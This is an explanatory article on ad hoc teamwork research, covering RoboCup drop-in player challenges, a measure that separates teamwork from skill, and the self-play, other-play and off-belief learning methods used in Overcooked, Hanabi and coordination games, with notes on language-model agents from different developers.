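# What ad hoc teamwork research teaches about AI agents cooperating with unfamiliar partners

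## What it means to cooperate without prior agreement

In artificial intelligence research, ad hoc teamwork is the problem of designing a single agent, meaning a robot or program that acts on its own, to cooperate well with unknown teammates its designer does not control. The usual illustration is pick-up soccer, in which strangers form a team and play, sometimes without a common language. They have not trained together, so each player has to work out where to stand and when to pass by watching the others. A good player will probably take the centre of the field among weaker teammates but may look for a supporting role among better ones.

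Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010), in *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, posed the problem to the field as a formal challenge. They asked for an agent that can "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks to which every team member can contribute. Bowling and McCracken (2005), in *Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams*, had already studied the problem in robot soccer, using teams of independent agents that knew nothing of one another, each with its own skills, strategies and ways of coordinating. They tried two techniques, one adaptive and one predictive, for fitting a single newcomer into an existing team.

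Stone and colleagues added a general test that compares two candidates, A and B, by how well a team scores with each of them. The experimenter starts with a pool of possible teammates and draws a team that can do the task to some minimum standard. They replace one randomly chosen member with A and record the team's score, then do the same with B in that place, keeping the other teammates and the task the same. After many draws, the candidate with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate. The result also depends on the pool, which the experimenter chooses. An agent that fits in well with one set of soccer programs might do badly with another.

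### The shared task

Researchers usually model the shared task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. At each time step $t$, the world is in a state $s_t$. Each agent $i$ receives a private observation $o_t^i$, which may cover only part of that state, and chooses an action $a_t^i$. The state and the combined actions $a_t$ determine the probabilities of the next state, and every agent receives the same reward $R(s_t, a_t)$. In soccer, the state is the position and motion of everything on the field, an observation is what one player can see, and the whole team receives a reward for scoring a goal.

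An agent's *policy* $\pi^i$ is its rule for acting. It maps everything the agent has observed and done so far to a probability for each possible action. A team's policies together make up a joint policy $\pi$, and the team's aim is to maximise the expected return

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make later rewards count for less. If the partner's policy is fixed, the policy that earns the most alongside it is the *best response* to it.

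Two games recur throughout this research. One is a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built to make coordination hard in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter, which earns both of them 20 points. At each step a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still or "interact" with whatever is in front of it. Rounds in their experiments last 400 steps. The five standard kitchens cause different problems. In Cramped Room the cooks mostly get in each other's way. In Forced Coordination neither cook can serve a dish alone, so they have to pass things to each other. In Counter Circuit the cooks do better with a less obvious strategy, handing onions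 over the counter instead of carrying them around it. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen, but neither knows what the other will do next.

*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed Hanabi, a card game for two to five players, as a test for AI. Each player holds four or five cards facing outward, visible to everyone else but not to the holder. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, and each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour in order from 1 to 5. On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or rank in another player's hand. Each hint uses a token, and the team starts with eight and gets one back for each discard or completed stack. If a player plays a card that does not fit, the team loses one of its three lives. The score is the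 number of cards in the stacks, at most 25. Under the published rules a team that loses all three lives scores zero, but much research counts the cards it had played by then, so scores from different papers are not always comparable. Since tokens are too scarce to describe every card in full, good players read more into a hint than its literal content. If someone uses a token to point at one red card, the likely reason is that the card is playable now.

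### Self-play and cross-play

The simplest way to produce a good team is *self-play*, which trains an agent with copies of itself and scores it the same way. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) shows what can go wrong, using the example of two robots heading straight for each other. They pass safely if both swerve right or both swerve left. Each of these is a *convention*, one of several equally good ways to coordinate that works only if all partners use the same one. A self-play run will settle on left or right more or less by chance. Robots from the same run will then never collide, but robots from two separate runs will crash half the time when paired.

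*Cross-play* is the test that catches this. It pairs agents from separate training runs, or from separate builders. For two players, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score as an average over the two ways of seating the pair. With $\alpha$ for the joint policy from one training run and $\beta$ for the joint policy from another, it is

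$$XP(\alpha, \beta) = \frac{J(\alpha^1, \beta^2) + J(\beta^1, \alpha^2)}{2}$$

The superscript marks the seat, so each run plays once in each seat. When agents score far better in self-play than in cross-play, they are relying on conventions that only their training partners share.

Self-play produced superhuman programs for chess, go and poker, but it can fail for teams. Carroll and colleagues attribute the difference to the payoffs. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an opponent's mistake can only help, but in a *common-payoff task*, where all agents receive the same reward, a partner's mistake hurts everyone. It hurts most when the agent was counting on a perfect partner. In their small example, an agent goes for a reward of 8 because it expects its partner to choose well. The partner chooses badly, and both receive 1, the worst possible outcome.

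Most of the field works on common-payoff tasks. Stone and colleagues assumed goals that were "perfectly aligned". Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research*, relaxed this slightly by allowing teammates private incentives, such as a midfielder's bonus for assists, provided that these do not conflict with the common task. Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas (2026), in *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals*, found that the vast majority of studies still give every agent the same reward. In a *mixed-motive task*, the agents' interests overlap only in part, so an agent has to decide whether to cooperate as well as how. It may have an incentive to *free-ride*, leaving the burdensome part of the work to its partner.

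### What each designer controls, and what designers may agree on

Ad hoc teamwork is often conflated with a related problem called *zero-shot coordination*. In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) posed this problem for independent firms whose agents, such as self-driving cars, must deal with one another in situations nobody can list in advance. The firms cannot agree on how the agents will behave in each situation, so what general training rule should they all adopt? In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), the designers first agree on a learning rule, then each trains agents with it separately, and the agents meet only afterwards, in cross-play.

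In ad hoc teamwork, a designer builds one agent to work with teammates without any prior agreement. Mirsky and colleagues list the absence of prior coordination and the lack of control over teammates as separate assumptions of the problem. The agent may influence its teammates, but its designer cannot reprogram them. Stone and colleagues give an example with three slot machines. The agent knows what each machine pays on average. Its teammate doesn't know this, cannot use the best machine, and always picks whichever of the other two has paid best so far. The agent has to weigh taking the best payout for itself against playing a poorer machine so that the teammate can see the result.

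The best agent for ad hoc teamwork can be the wrong agent for zero-shot coordination. Suppose two players each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9, and the players have no shared names for the levers. If the partner comes from a population of self-play agents, each of which has arbitrarily settled on one of the nine levers worth 1, an ad hoc agent that has to match it on the first pull should also choose among those nine. Its expected reward is then about 0.11, while the 0.9 lever would earn it nothing. Two designers who can agree on a training rule do much better, because the rule can select the 0.9 lever, the only one that can be identified without a name, and both agents earn 0.9. If the game has a second round, an ad hoc agent that saw its self-play partner's first pull can copy it and earn 1 from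 then on. Hu and colleagues note that ad hoc teamwork usually involves learning about the partner during play, while pure zero-shot coordination leaves no time for it.

Mirsky and colleagues classify zero-shot coordination as a special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all agents receive identical rewards. But identical rewards don't seem enough to define it, because both versions of the lever game have them, and the right choice still depends on whether the partner's designer accepted the same rule.

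The problem disappears if the designers agree on too much in advance. Hu and colleagues allowed a shared learning algorithm but no shared labels for actions and observations. Treutlein and colleagues proved that the best solution under those rules includes an arbitrary tie-breaking rule, which is the kind of prearranged choice the problem was meant to exclude. They proposed a stricter version in which designers may share high-level ideas for an algorithm, but not code, parameters or random seeds (the numbers that start a program's random choices). They concede that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague.

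### Three pairs of agents

Two robots from rival laboratories face a problem of ad hoc teamwork when they play on the same side in a pick-up soccer match, because neither laboratory can change the other's robot and the laboratories have agreed on nothing beyond the rules. Stone and colleagues still allow the designer to know the pool of possible teammates, or at least some limits on it, such as a top speed of two metres per second. If the laboratories agreed to train their robots by the same general method, the problem would become zero-shot coordination. If they fixed roles and signals before kick-off, as the programmers of an ordinary robot soccer team do, it would be neither ad hoc teamwork nor zero-shot coordination.

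Two training runs of the same algorithm are a stranger case because one researcher controls both agents and could make them match. The researcher leaves them unmatched so that they can stand in for two designers who follow the same rule. Wolski and colleagues tested whether they are a fair stand-in, which had been an open question. They wrote 22 versions of other-play, a training rule meant to avoid arbitrary conventions, and trained each from eight random seeds on a game built as an alternative to Hanabi. They dropped half the versions because the agents played too poorly even with partners from the same version. Among the other eleven, agents scored an average of 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from a different one, but the difference is not meaningful. This is reassuring for other-play in this game, but the test did not cover partners trained with a different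 rule. Researchers can also use separate runs to study the other problem, in which teammates are outside the designer's control. In *N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Wang, Rahman and colleagues (2024) trained teams with five different algorithms to serve as such teammates, and kept some back as *held-out partners*, which the new agents met only in testing.

The last pair is two language-model agents from different companies. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. A *language-model agent* is a system in which such a model chooses the actions, writes the messages or writes the program that acts. Unless the companies have agreed on a training rule for such meetings, each faces ad hoc teamwork, much like the rival laboratories. One difference is that Hu and colleagues ruled out shared labels, whereas two language models have words for nearly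 everything and many of the same associations with those words. They can therefore use *focal points*, which are options that partners choose without talking because they stand out to all of them, as a famous landmark might for two friends who have lost each other in New York.

Such meetings are becoming a common design problem. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) expect more and more systems to combine agents from independent developers, each with its own information, tools and permissions. One response is a common protocol such as Agent2Agent, which lets agents from different vendors find each other, hand over tasks and return results. Google released it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026, according to Ghumare (2026) in *A2A v1.0 Builder's Guide Part 1*. But in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, Rijo (2026) reported in November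 that only 5 of 22 AI firms used it. Davidson and colleagues also doubt that protocols can be enough, since nobody can write one for every situation in advance or force it on agents that other parties run. Agents that share a message format can still lack a shared plan. For example, two agents can exchange valid messages about a trip while each waits for the other to book the flight.

The companies' customers may also want different things. When one agent rents a hall for a client and another sells the hall's free dates, both sides gain from a deal but have opposing interests on price.

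## Separating teamwork from skill in pick-up robot soccer

A fast, accurate player can raise its team's score while ignoring everyone else on the field. This is a problem for any test that ranks ad hoc teammates by team results, including the one Stone and colleagues proposed. Researchers ran into it when they began holding pick-up robot soccer games with agents from different laboratories, and they eventually tried to subtract the effect of individual skill from the score.

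### The drop-in challenges

RoboCup is an annual robotics competition that began in 1997. In its ordinary soccer games, each laboratory programs a whole team, so it can decide in advance how its players will choose who goes to the ball and who defends. In 2013 the organisers added drop-in player challenges, in which each laboratory contributed one or two players to a mixed team. MacAlpine, Genter and colleagues (2014) describe the first of these in *The RoboCup 2013 Drop-In Player Challenges*. They helped run the challenges and also competed in them as UT Austin Villa, the University of Texas at Austin's team.

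Three leagues took part. In the 2D simulation league, players choose among simple commands such as dash, turn and kick, so results depend mostly on strategy. In the 3D simulation league, each player is a simulated humanoid with 22 joints, and its program also has to make it walk and kick without falling over. In the Standard Platform League, every laboratory uses the same real robot, a 57-centimetre humanoid called the Nao, so only the software differs.

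The organisers tried to keep out any coordination that the players already shared. Most 2D teams had built on the same public code, which came with formations for eleven players, so the organisers cut the sides to seven players, two from each of three laboratories plus a standard goalkeeper. The 3D sides had ten players from five laboratories and no goalkeeper, to make goals more likely. In one game whose line-up UT Austin Villa published, its two players joined pairs from Bahia3D, Photon, BoldHearts and RoboCanes, so each player had one familiar teammate and eight unfamiliar ones.

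Players could send their teammates short messages in a format published beforehand, giving, for example, their own position and the ball's. The format was optional, and in the 3D league only UT Austin Villa used it. Its agent could compare teammates' reports with what it saw and ignore the inaccurate ones, but it received no reports from unfamiliar teammates.

A simple algorithm picked the two teams for each game one player at a time, always choosing the entrant that had played the fewest games so far. It broke ties by choosing the entrant that had played against the fewest of the players already on the other team, and then the one that had played with the fewest of those already on its own team. It stopped once every entrant had played against every other, which took seven games for the nine 2D entrants and four for the ten 3D entrants.

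In both simulation leagues, an entrant's score was the number of goals its side scored minus the number it let in, averaged over all its games. The physical league combined this average with marks from human judges.

### What the replays changed

Seven games were far too few to rank the entrants reliably. After the event, MacAlpine and colleagues replayed the 2D challenge with the programs the teams had released. Nine entrants can form 840 match-ups of three against three, and they ran each one five times, for a total of 4,200 games. AUTMasterminds, which had finished last at RoboCup with an average goal difference of -2.8, came third in the replay with an average of 1.71. Some of the change might come from running the programs on different computers, but a swing that large is unsurprising when each entrant has played only a handful of games.

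WrightEagle's result also looked worse in the replay. This Chinese team had won the ordinary 2D competition that year, and it beat UT Austin Villa by an average of 6.5 goals in ordinary games. With unfamiliar teammates it came last, and its sides lost by an average of 6.2 goals. Luck can't explain its ordinary results, at least over the longer run. Prokopenko, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *RoboCup 2D Soccer Simulation League*, played WrightEagle's 2015 team against the best eight teams of 2016, over 1,000 games per pairing, and it ranked third in the combined field.

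It is unclear why a team as strong as WrightEagle did so badly with unfamiliar teammates. MacAlpine and colleagues could not collect the other teams' strategies in 2013, and they treat WrightEagle as an outlier. Its players may have depended on movements that only their usual teammates make. But its program could also have malfunctioned because it was playing in a team of seven or without the coach, which the challenge left out.

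UT Austin Villa, by contrast, ranked higher with unfamiliar teammates (fourth) than in the ordinary 2D competition (eighth). MacAlpine and colleagues suggest this is because their players kept switching roles to fill gaps, while most entrants used fixed roles. When they gave their agent fixed roles, its average goal difference fell from 1.66 to 1.47. The standard error of each average (a measure of its uncertainty) is about 0.15, so the drop is weak evidence for their explanation.

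In the 3D league, the researchers replayed all 126 possible match-ups five times each, for 630 games. UT Austin Villa rose from a tie for seventh to second, with an average goal difference of 0.784. The researchers then tried variants of their agent in the same games. The most successful variant only dribbled and never kicked the ball. Its average goal difference was 1.370, well above the normal version's and also above the 1.159 of FCPortugal, the winner of the replay.

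Their explanation is that UT Austin Villa had better basic skills than most of the players around it. It had won the 3D world championship in 2011 and 2012 and come second in 2013, so a pass would usually give the ball to a less skilled player. Dribbling was a sensible choice with that pool of teammates, and by Stone and colleagues' standard the dribbler was the better ad hoc teammate because its teams did better. But the agent did not detect that its teammates were weak, and it would have dribbled just as much among champions. RoboCup stated in its rules for the 2015 version that the aim was to develop players that can "be good teammates", but average goal difference can reward an agent that never passes.

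### Good teams and good teammates

Comparing each team's rank in the ordinary competition with its rank among strangers is one way to see how much the challenges depended on skill. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. MacAlpine and Stone (2017), in *Evaluating Ad Hoc Teamwork Performance in Drop-In Player Challenges*, suspected from such comparisons that average goal difference mainly measured individual skill. The table gives their correlations for the 3D league and those that Genter, Laue and Stone (2016), in *Three years of the RoboCup standard platform league drop-in player competition*, found for the physical robots. The 2D figure follows from the ranks that MacAlpine and colleagues published.

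| League | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D simulation | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Physical robots | 0.73 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| 2D simulation | 0.02 | – | – |

The 2D correlation depends heavily on one team, WrightEagle. Excluding that team raises the correlation from 0.02 to about 0.45. The 0.73 correlation for physical robots in 2013 comes from only six teams.

The low correlations for physical robots in 2014 and 2015 may only mean that those contests measured everything less precisely, not that they measured teamwork better. Noise in either ranking pulls a correlation towards zero. Each robot played six to eight games a year, and the physical league couldn't replay them to reduce the noise. For the 3D league, the organisers found that average goal differences settled down only after about half of all possible match-ups. Even eight games could give a misleading ranking in that league.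 In 2015 CIT3D came second at the event, but seventh when MacAlpine and Stone replayed the contest over 1,260 games.

### Judging real robots

The physical contests were still a large experiment by the standards of robotics. Genter and colleagues counted 56 entries from 30 organisations over the three years. The 38 games had 510 minutes of play, or roughly 85 hours when added up across the robots. The number of teams grew from 6 to 27 after the league made the contest compulsory in 2014 and 2015.

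With so few games, the organisers relied on human judges to recognise good teamwork that the scores might not reflect. Genter, Laue and Stone report in *The RoboCup 2014 SPL Drop-in Player Competition* that in early trials, robots that mostly stood and watched got better marks than robots that tried to play, because the active ones kept bumping into teammates or taking the ball from them. The organisers added a mark for taking part so that teams wouldn't settle for staying out of the way. Judges were often distracted or unsure when to award points, and Genter and colleagues doubt that the marks were very accurate.

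Goal difference was also a flawed measure, since every robot on a side gets the same result. UTH-CAR missed most of its games in 2014, and the judges placed it last of 23, but it tied for sixteenth on goal difference. rUNSWift, the champion of the ordinary competition, had the second-best marks from the judges but tied for thirteenth on goal difference, which left it ninth overall.

The physical league also tried to make the players communicate. It made the message format compulsory in 2014, but nobody checked whether teams complied. In 2015 it barred robots from the field until they sent the required messages. Robots then sent messages, but the rule couldn't ensure that the messages were accurate or that anyone used them. Of the 19 laboratories that described how they handled messages in 2015, seven ignored everything they received and three checked whether it was plausible. They had some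 reason for mistrust, because robots that had lost track of their own position also sent wrong positions for the ball, and Genter and colleagues found that some teammates sent consistently incorrect information. One laboratory, B-Human, compared each teammate's reports of the ball with its own robot's observations and trusted a teammate only after several matches. It won the contest in 2013 and 2014 and came second in 2015. The team that came fifth in 2015 ignored all messages and just looked for the ball and kicked it.

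At the end of the 2014 and 2015 contests, the five best drop-in players played together against that year's champion. In 2014 they lost 4–2 to rUNSWift, a respectable result against a team that had let in one goal in seven ordinary games. In 2015 they lost 5–0, and several of the drop-in players often went for the ball at once. Genter and colleagues suggest that the laboratories had programmed these robots to be wary of teammates, and that the robots could not adjust when their teammates were good.

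### Subtracting skill from the score

MacAlpine and Stone wanted to measure an agent's teamwork separately from how well it walks or kicks. They use the agent's skill alone to predict how well it should do in mixed teams, then check whether it does better or worse than predicted.

They first let every pair of agents play each other in unmixed teams. For agents $a$ and $b$, $\text{relSkill}(a,b)$ is the average number of goals that a team made up only of copies of $a$ scores against a team of copies of $b$, minus the number it lets in. To predict the result of a game between two mixed teams $A$ and $B$, they average this over all pairs of opponents:

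$$\text{score}(A,B) = \frac{1}{|A||B|}\sum_{a\in A,\; b\in B}\text{relSkill}(a,b)$$

An agent's skill score, $\text{skillAGD}(a)$, is its average predicted goal difference over all possible mixed games (AGD stands for average goal difference). With four agents and two on each side, $a$ can play with $b$, with $c$ or with $d$. Each predicted score is a sum of four relSkill values divided by 4. When the three scores are added together, each value that involves $a$ appears twice. The values that don't involve $a$ cancel, because $\text{relSkill}(b,c) = -\text{relSkill}(c,b)$. Dividing by the three games leaves

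$$\text{skillAGD}(a) = \frac{\text{relSkill}(a,b)+\text{relSkill}(a,c)+\text{relSkill}(a,d)}{6}$$

The same thing happens with $N$ agents and $K$ on each side. Any given rival is on the other side in $K/(N-1)$ of the games that $a$ plays, and each pair of opponents makes up $1/K^2$ of the predicted score. Multiplying the two gives the general formula:

$$\text{skillAGD}(a) = \frac{1}{K(N-1)}\sum_{b\neq a}\text{relSkill}(a,b)$$

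The last step compares the prediction with $\text{dropinAGD}(a)$, the average goal difference that $a$ actually gets in mixed games:

$$\text{teamworkAGD}(a) = \text{dropinAGD}(a) - \text{skillAGD}(a)$$

A positive value means that the agent's mixed teams do better than its skill predicts.

To test the measure, MacAlpine and Stone made ten agents for the 3D league whose teamwork they already knew. Five differed only in their top walking speed, from 60% to 100% of the maximum, and went to the ball only when they were the closest player on their side. The other five had the same speeds but deliberately poor teamwork. They went for the ball even if an unfamiliar teammate was closer or already had it. They did this only with unfamiliar teammates, so on a team of their own copies they played exactly like the normal agents of the same speed.

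In unmixed games, the full-speed agent beat the four slower speeds by 0.24, 0.78, 1.36 and 1.73 goals on average, which add up to 4.11. Each slower speed occurs twice among the ten agents, once with normal and once with poor teamwork, and the full-speed agent's difference from its own poor-teamwork twin counts as zero. With ten agents and five on each side, its skill score is

$$\text{skillAGD} = \frac{2 \times 4.11}{5 \times 9} \approx 0.183$$

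The twin has the same skill score. But over 1,260 mixed games, the normal version had an average goal difference of 0.204 and the twin only 0.109. The measure therefore gives

$$0.204 - 0.183 = 0.021 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.109 - 0.183 = -0.074$$

All five normal agents ranked above all five with poor teamwork. Plain goal difference didn't separate the two groups, since it put the full-speed agent with poor teamwork above the normal agents with 80%, 70% and 60% speed. That ranking is reasonable for choosing a player to win the next game, because the fast player that crowds its teammates brings in more goals than a slower one that leaves them room. But it is misleading if the aim is to find out which behaviour helps a team.

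### Where the measure goes wrong

The slow agents scored suspiciously well even in this test. All the normal agents followed the same rule about when to go to the ball, but the one with 70% speed scored 0.135 and the full-speed one scored 0.021. In a second test, with speeds down to 40%, the slowest agent scored 0.440, and an agent with poor teamwork and 50% speed scored higher than three faster normal agents.

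A likely reason is that the prediction treats an agent's weakness as if it averaged out over a team. A whole team of very slow players loses heavily, but in a mixed team, faster teammates can cover for one slow player. The prediction for the slow player is then too low, and the measure counts the difference as good teamwork.

MacAlpine and Stone correct for this bias with reference agents that have the same teamwork but different levels of skill, so any difference in their teamworkAGD must come from the bias. The correction for each reference agent is the amount that brings its teamworkAGD to zero. They plot these corrections against skill and use a curve through them to find the correction for every other agent. In the second test, this was enough to put all the agents with poor teamwork below all the normal ones.

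The researchers applied the normalised version to the ten entrants of the 2015 3D challenge and five reference agents. Fifteen agents can form 378,378 match-ups, so the researchers ran 1,000 and estimated the rest with a regression that gives each agent a strength and each pair of agents a value as teammates and as opponents. UT Austin Villa came first with 0.375. Its agent avoids running into teammates, whereas most agents with low values before normalisation got in their teammates' way. FUT-K, which had come second in the ordinary competition, scored -0.228.

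The correction can be very large. It lowered HfutEngine3D, one of the weakest entrants, from 0.654, the highest uncorrected value of any entrant, to -0.446. The curve passes exactly through all five reference points, so it can bend sharply between them. It gave HfutEngine3D a bigger correction than it gave the slowest reference agent, which was weaker still. With so few reference points, the exact values for the weakest teams don't mean much.

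The other flaw, which is harder to repair, is that games between unmixed teams are only a stand-in for individual skill. MacAlpine and Stone acknowledge this, since a team of copies can also be good at working with itself. Suppose a laboratory teaches its players a passing routine that only they know. They win more unmixed games, so their skill score rises. Their teamworkAGD then falls, even though they play with strangers exactly as before and get the same results. The measure is close to the gap between self-play and cross-play performance. It would have given WrightEagle a very poor value in 2013, but would not have shown whether the players relied on private conventions or got in everyone's way.

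A better baseline would be how well an agent does the task alone, but no agent can play a soccer match alone. Language models, however, can do many shared tasks by themselves. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5, and scored each one only on tasks it had solved alone. Models of nearly equal general capability differed by up to 11 points out of 100 as teammates.

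## Arbitrary conventions and how to avoid them

A soccer team can win more games with a passing routine that only its own players know, but a newcomer can't join in. Agents trained by self-play tend to invent such routines without being programmed to. Hu and colleagues used the lever game to show why. In its simplest form, two players each choose one of ten levers and earn 1 if they choose the same one. Without shared names for the levers, they can only pick at random, so they match with probability 1/10 and their expected reward is 0.1. Lowering one lever's value to 0.9 makes it recognisable, so two strangers who both see this can choose it and earn 0.9.

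Self-play misses this opportunity because it trains both players together. They can learn to coordinate on any of the nine levers worth 1 and get the full reward, so successful training never leads them to choose the 0.9 lever.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with a strong self-play method, varying the random seed and the neural network's structure. The agents averaged 23.97 out of 25 with copies of themselves and 2.52 with each other. One agent hinted at a certain colour to get the partner's first card discarded, while another took the same hint as an instruction to play its second card.

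### Cat and Dog

In the lever game, an agent can't learn anything about its partner or tell it anything. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduces a small game, now known as Cat and Dog, in which an agent can inform its partner either through a private code or by a safe route that reduces the reward. Alice sees an animal that is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob is behind a barrier. Alice can bail out, which ends the game with a reward of 1. She can remove the barrier, which subtracts 5 from the reward but lets Bob see the animal. Or she can switch on a light bulb on Bob's side or leave it off, either without a penalty. Unless Alice has bailed out, Bob then either names the animal, for a reward of 10 if he is right and -10 if he is wrong, or bails out for 0.5. They share all rewards.

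If Alice removes the barrier, Bob names the animal correctly and they earn 10 - 5 = 5. They can earn the full 10 by using the light, but only if they use the same code, and "on means cat" works just as well as "on means dog". When Hu and colleagues paired agents from ten self-play runs, about half the pairs earned 10 and the others earned -10. The average is close to 0, so these agents would have done better by bailing out at once.

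Suppose Alice thinks that Bob will read her signal correctly with probability $p$. The expected reward from signalling is

$$10p - 10(1-p) = 20p - 10$$

This is more than 5 only if $p$ is above 3/4. With a stranger who is equally likely to use either code, $p$ is 1/2 and signalling is worth nothing.

If Bob thinks his best guess is right with probability $q$, guessing earns $20q - 10$ on average, which beats the 0.5 for bailing out only if $q$ is above 0.525. If he has no idea what the light means, he should therefore bail out, and Alice's signal then earns 0.5, less than the 1 she gets by bailing out herself. Removing the barrier is the best choice between strangers because Bob doesn't need a convention to recognise a cat. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this game, and Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast relied on the light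 instead.

### Other-play

Other-play, the training rule that Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, makes arbitrary codes useless during training. It relies on the symmetries of a task, which are ways of relabelling its states, actions and observations without changing the probabilities or rewards. Reshuffling the nine equal levers is one example. Another is swapping the colours in Hanabi, where the five colours can be arranged in 5! = 120 ways, as *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) points out.

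Self-play looks for the pair of policies with the highest return $J(\pi^1, \pi^2)$. Other-play instead maximises

$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries and $\phi(\pi^2)$ is the partner's policy after a random relabelling. In practice, each agent gets its own relabelling at the start of every training game and keeps it until the end. One agent's red cards might look blue to the other, so a code that gives red a special meaning will usually fail.

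In the lever game, let both agents pull the 0.9 lever with probability $r$ and otherwise pull one of the other nine. Relabelling means that two pulls among the nine match only one time in nine, so the agents expect

$$J_{OP} = 0.9r^2 + \frac{(1-r)^2}{9}$$

This is 0.11 at $r = 0$ and reaches its maximum of 0.9 at $r = 1$. In Cat and Dog, relabelling the light makes an otherwise perfect code score 10 or -10 with equal probability, so the best policy under other-play is to remove the barrier.

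In Hanabi, adding other-play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Training agents to also predict whether a card was playable or safe to discard, a task designed for Hanabi, did slightly better without other-play, at 17.65, and combining the two methods reached 22.07. Some private codes survived the relabelling of colours. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works equally well however the colours are rearranged.

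Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. The players averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, counting points scored before a team lost its last life. The other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two. The self-play agent in this test had averaged 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. A good cross-play score between runs of one program therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will play well with people.

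### Off-belief learning

Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced along with Cat and Dog, also deals with codes that don't depend on a symmetry. It restricts what an agent may infer from its partner's behaviour. The agent interprets all past actions as if they came from a fixed policy $\pi_0$, usually a random one, but plans as if everyone will follow the new policy, $\pi_1$, from now on.

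In Cat and Dog, one can work this out backwards. If Bob sees the light on, he learns nothing, because a random Alice would switch it on equally often for cats and dogs, so he bails out for 0.5. If the barrier is gone, he can see the animal and names it. Alice can predict both responses. She expects 0.5 from the light, 1 from bailing out and 5 from removing the barrier, so she removes the barrier.

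The agent must treat only past actions as random. If Alice also assumed Bob would act at random in future, she would expect removing the barrier to earn $(10 - 10 + 0.5)/3 - 5$, or about -4.83, and would bail out instead. Hu and colleagues saw this in agents trained as best responses to a random partner. Their off-belief agents learned to remove the barrier and earned 5, whether paired with copies of themselves or with each other.

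Formally, let $\tau^i$ be everything that agent $i$ has seen and done, and let $\tau$ be the full history, including what is hidden from it. The value of a situation is

$$V^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(\tau^i) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\left[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\right]$$

Here $B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)$ is what the agent would believe about the full history if everyone had played $\pi_0$ so far, and $V^{\pi_1}(\tau)$ is the expected return if everyone plays $\pi_1$ from that point. The policy $\pi_1$ favours actions with higher values, and the temperature setting controls how strongly. Hu and colleagues proved that there is exactly one $\pi_1$ for a given $\pi_0$ and temperature, so separate training runs should end up with the same policy.

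A designer can repeat the procedure with $\pi_1$ in place of the random policy. In Hanabi, an agent at the first level takes a green hint to mean only that the card is green. A second-level agent assumes its partner hints as a first-level agent would, and so tends to point out useful cards. The table gives average two-player scores from Hu and colleagues' tests. The last three columns show scores with an other-play agent that hints mainly by rank, a similar agent that got extra reward in training for hinting by colour, and an agent that imitates human games.

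| Training rule | Own copies | Separate runs | Rank hinter | Colour hinter | Human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 | 16.76 |

The first level shows that a team can score nearly 21 points in Hanabi without any conventions. Other-play has the best score with the rank hinter only because that partner comes from its own training runs. It averages only 4.05 with the colour hinter, a competent partner with different habits. Off-belief agents are much more flexible, although those trained beyond the second level do slightly worse with the rank hinter.

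Off-belief learning guarantees a single policy only when players take turns. In a game with one simultaneous move, it is the same as self-play. Hu and colleagues suggest ordering the moves and hiding the first from the second player, but this works poorly in the lever game. The second player treats the first pull as random, so it expects to earn 0.1 from each full-value lever and only 0.09 from the recognisable 0.9 lever. The first player expects the second to avoid the 0.9 lever and avoids it too. At a low temperature, both choose at random among the other nine and earn about 0.11 on average. Their policies are the same in every run, but they miss the solution that other-play finds.

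### The training rule as an agreement

An obvious objection is that agreeing on a training rule is itself a prior agreement, about algorithms instead of levers or hints. Hu and colleagues argue in their other-play paper that if one designer uses other-play, the other can't do better than to use it too. But this doesn't help a designer whose partner has never heard of the rule, as other-play's score of 8.55 with the human imitator shows.

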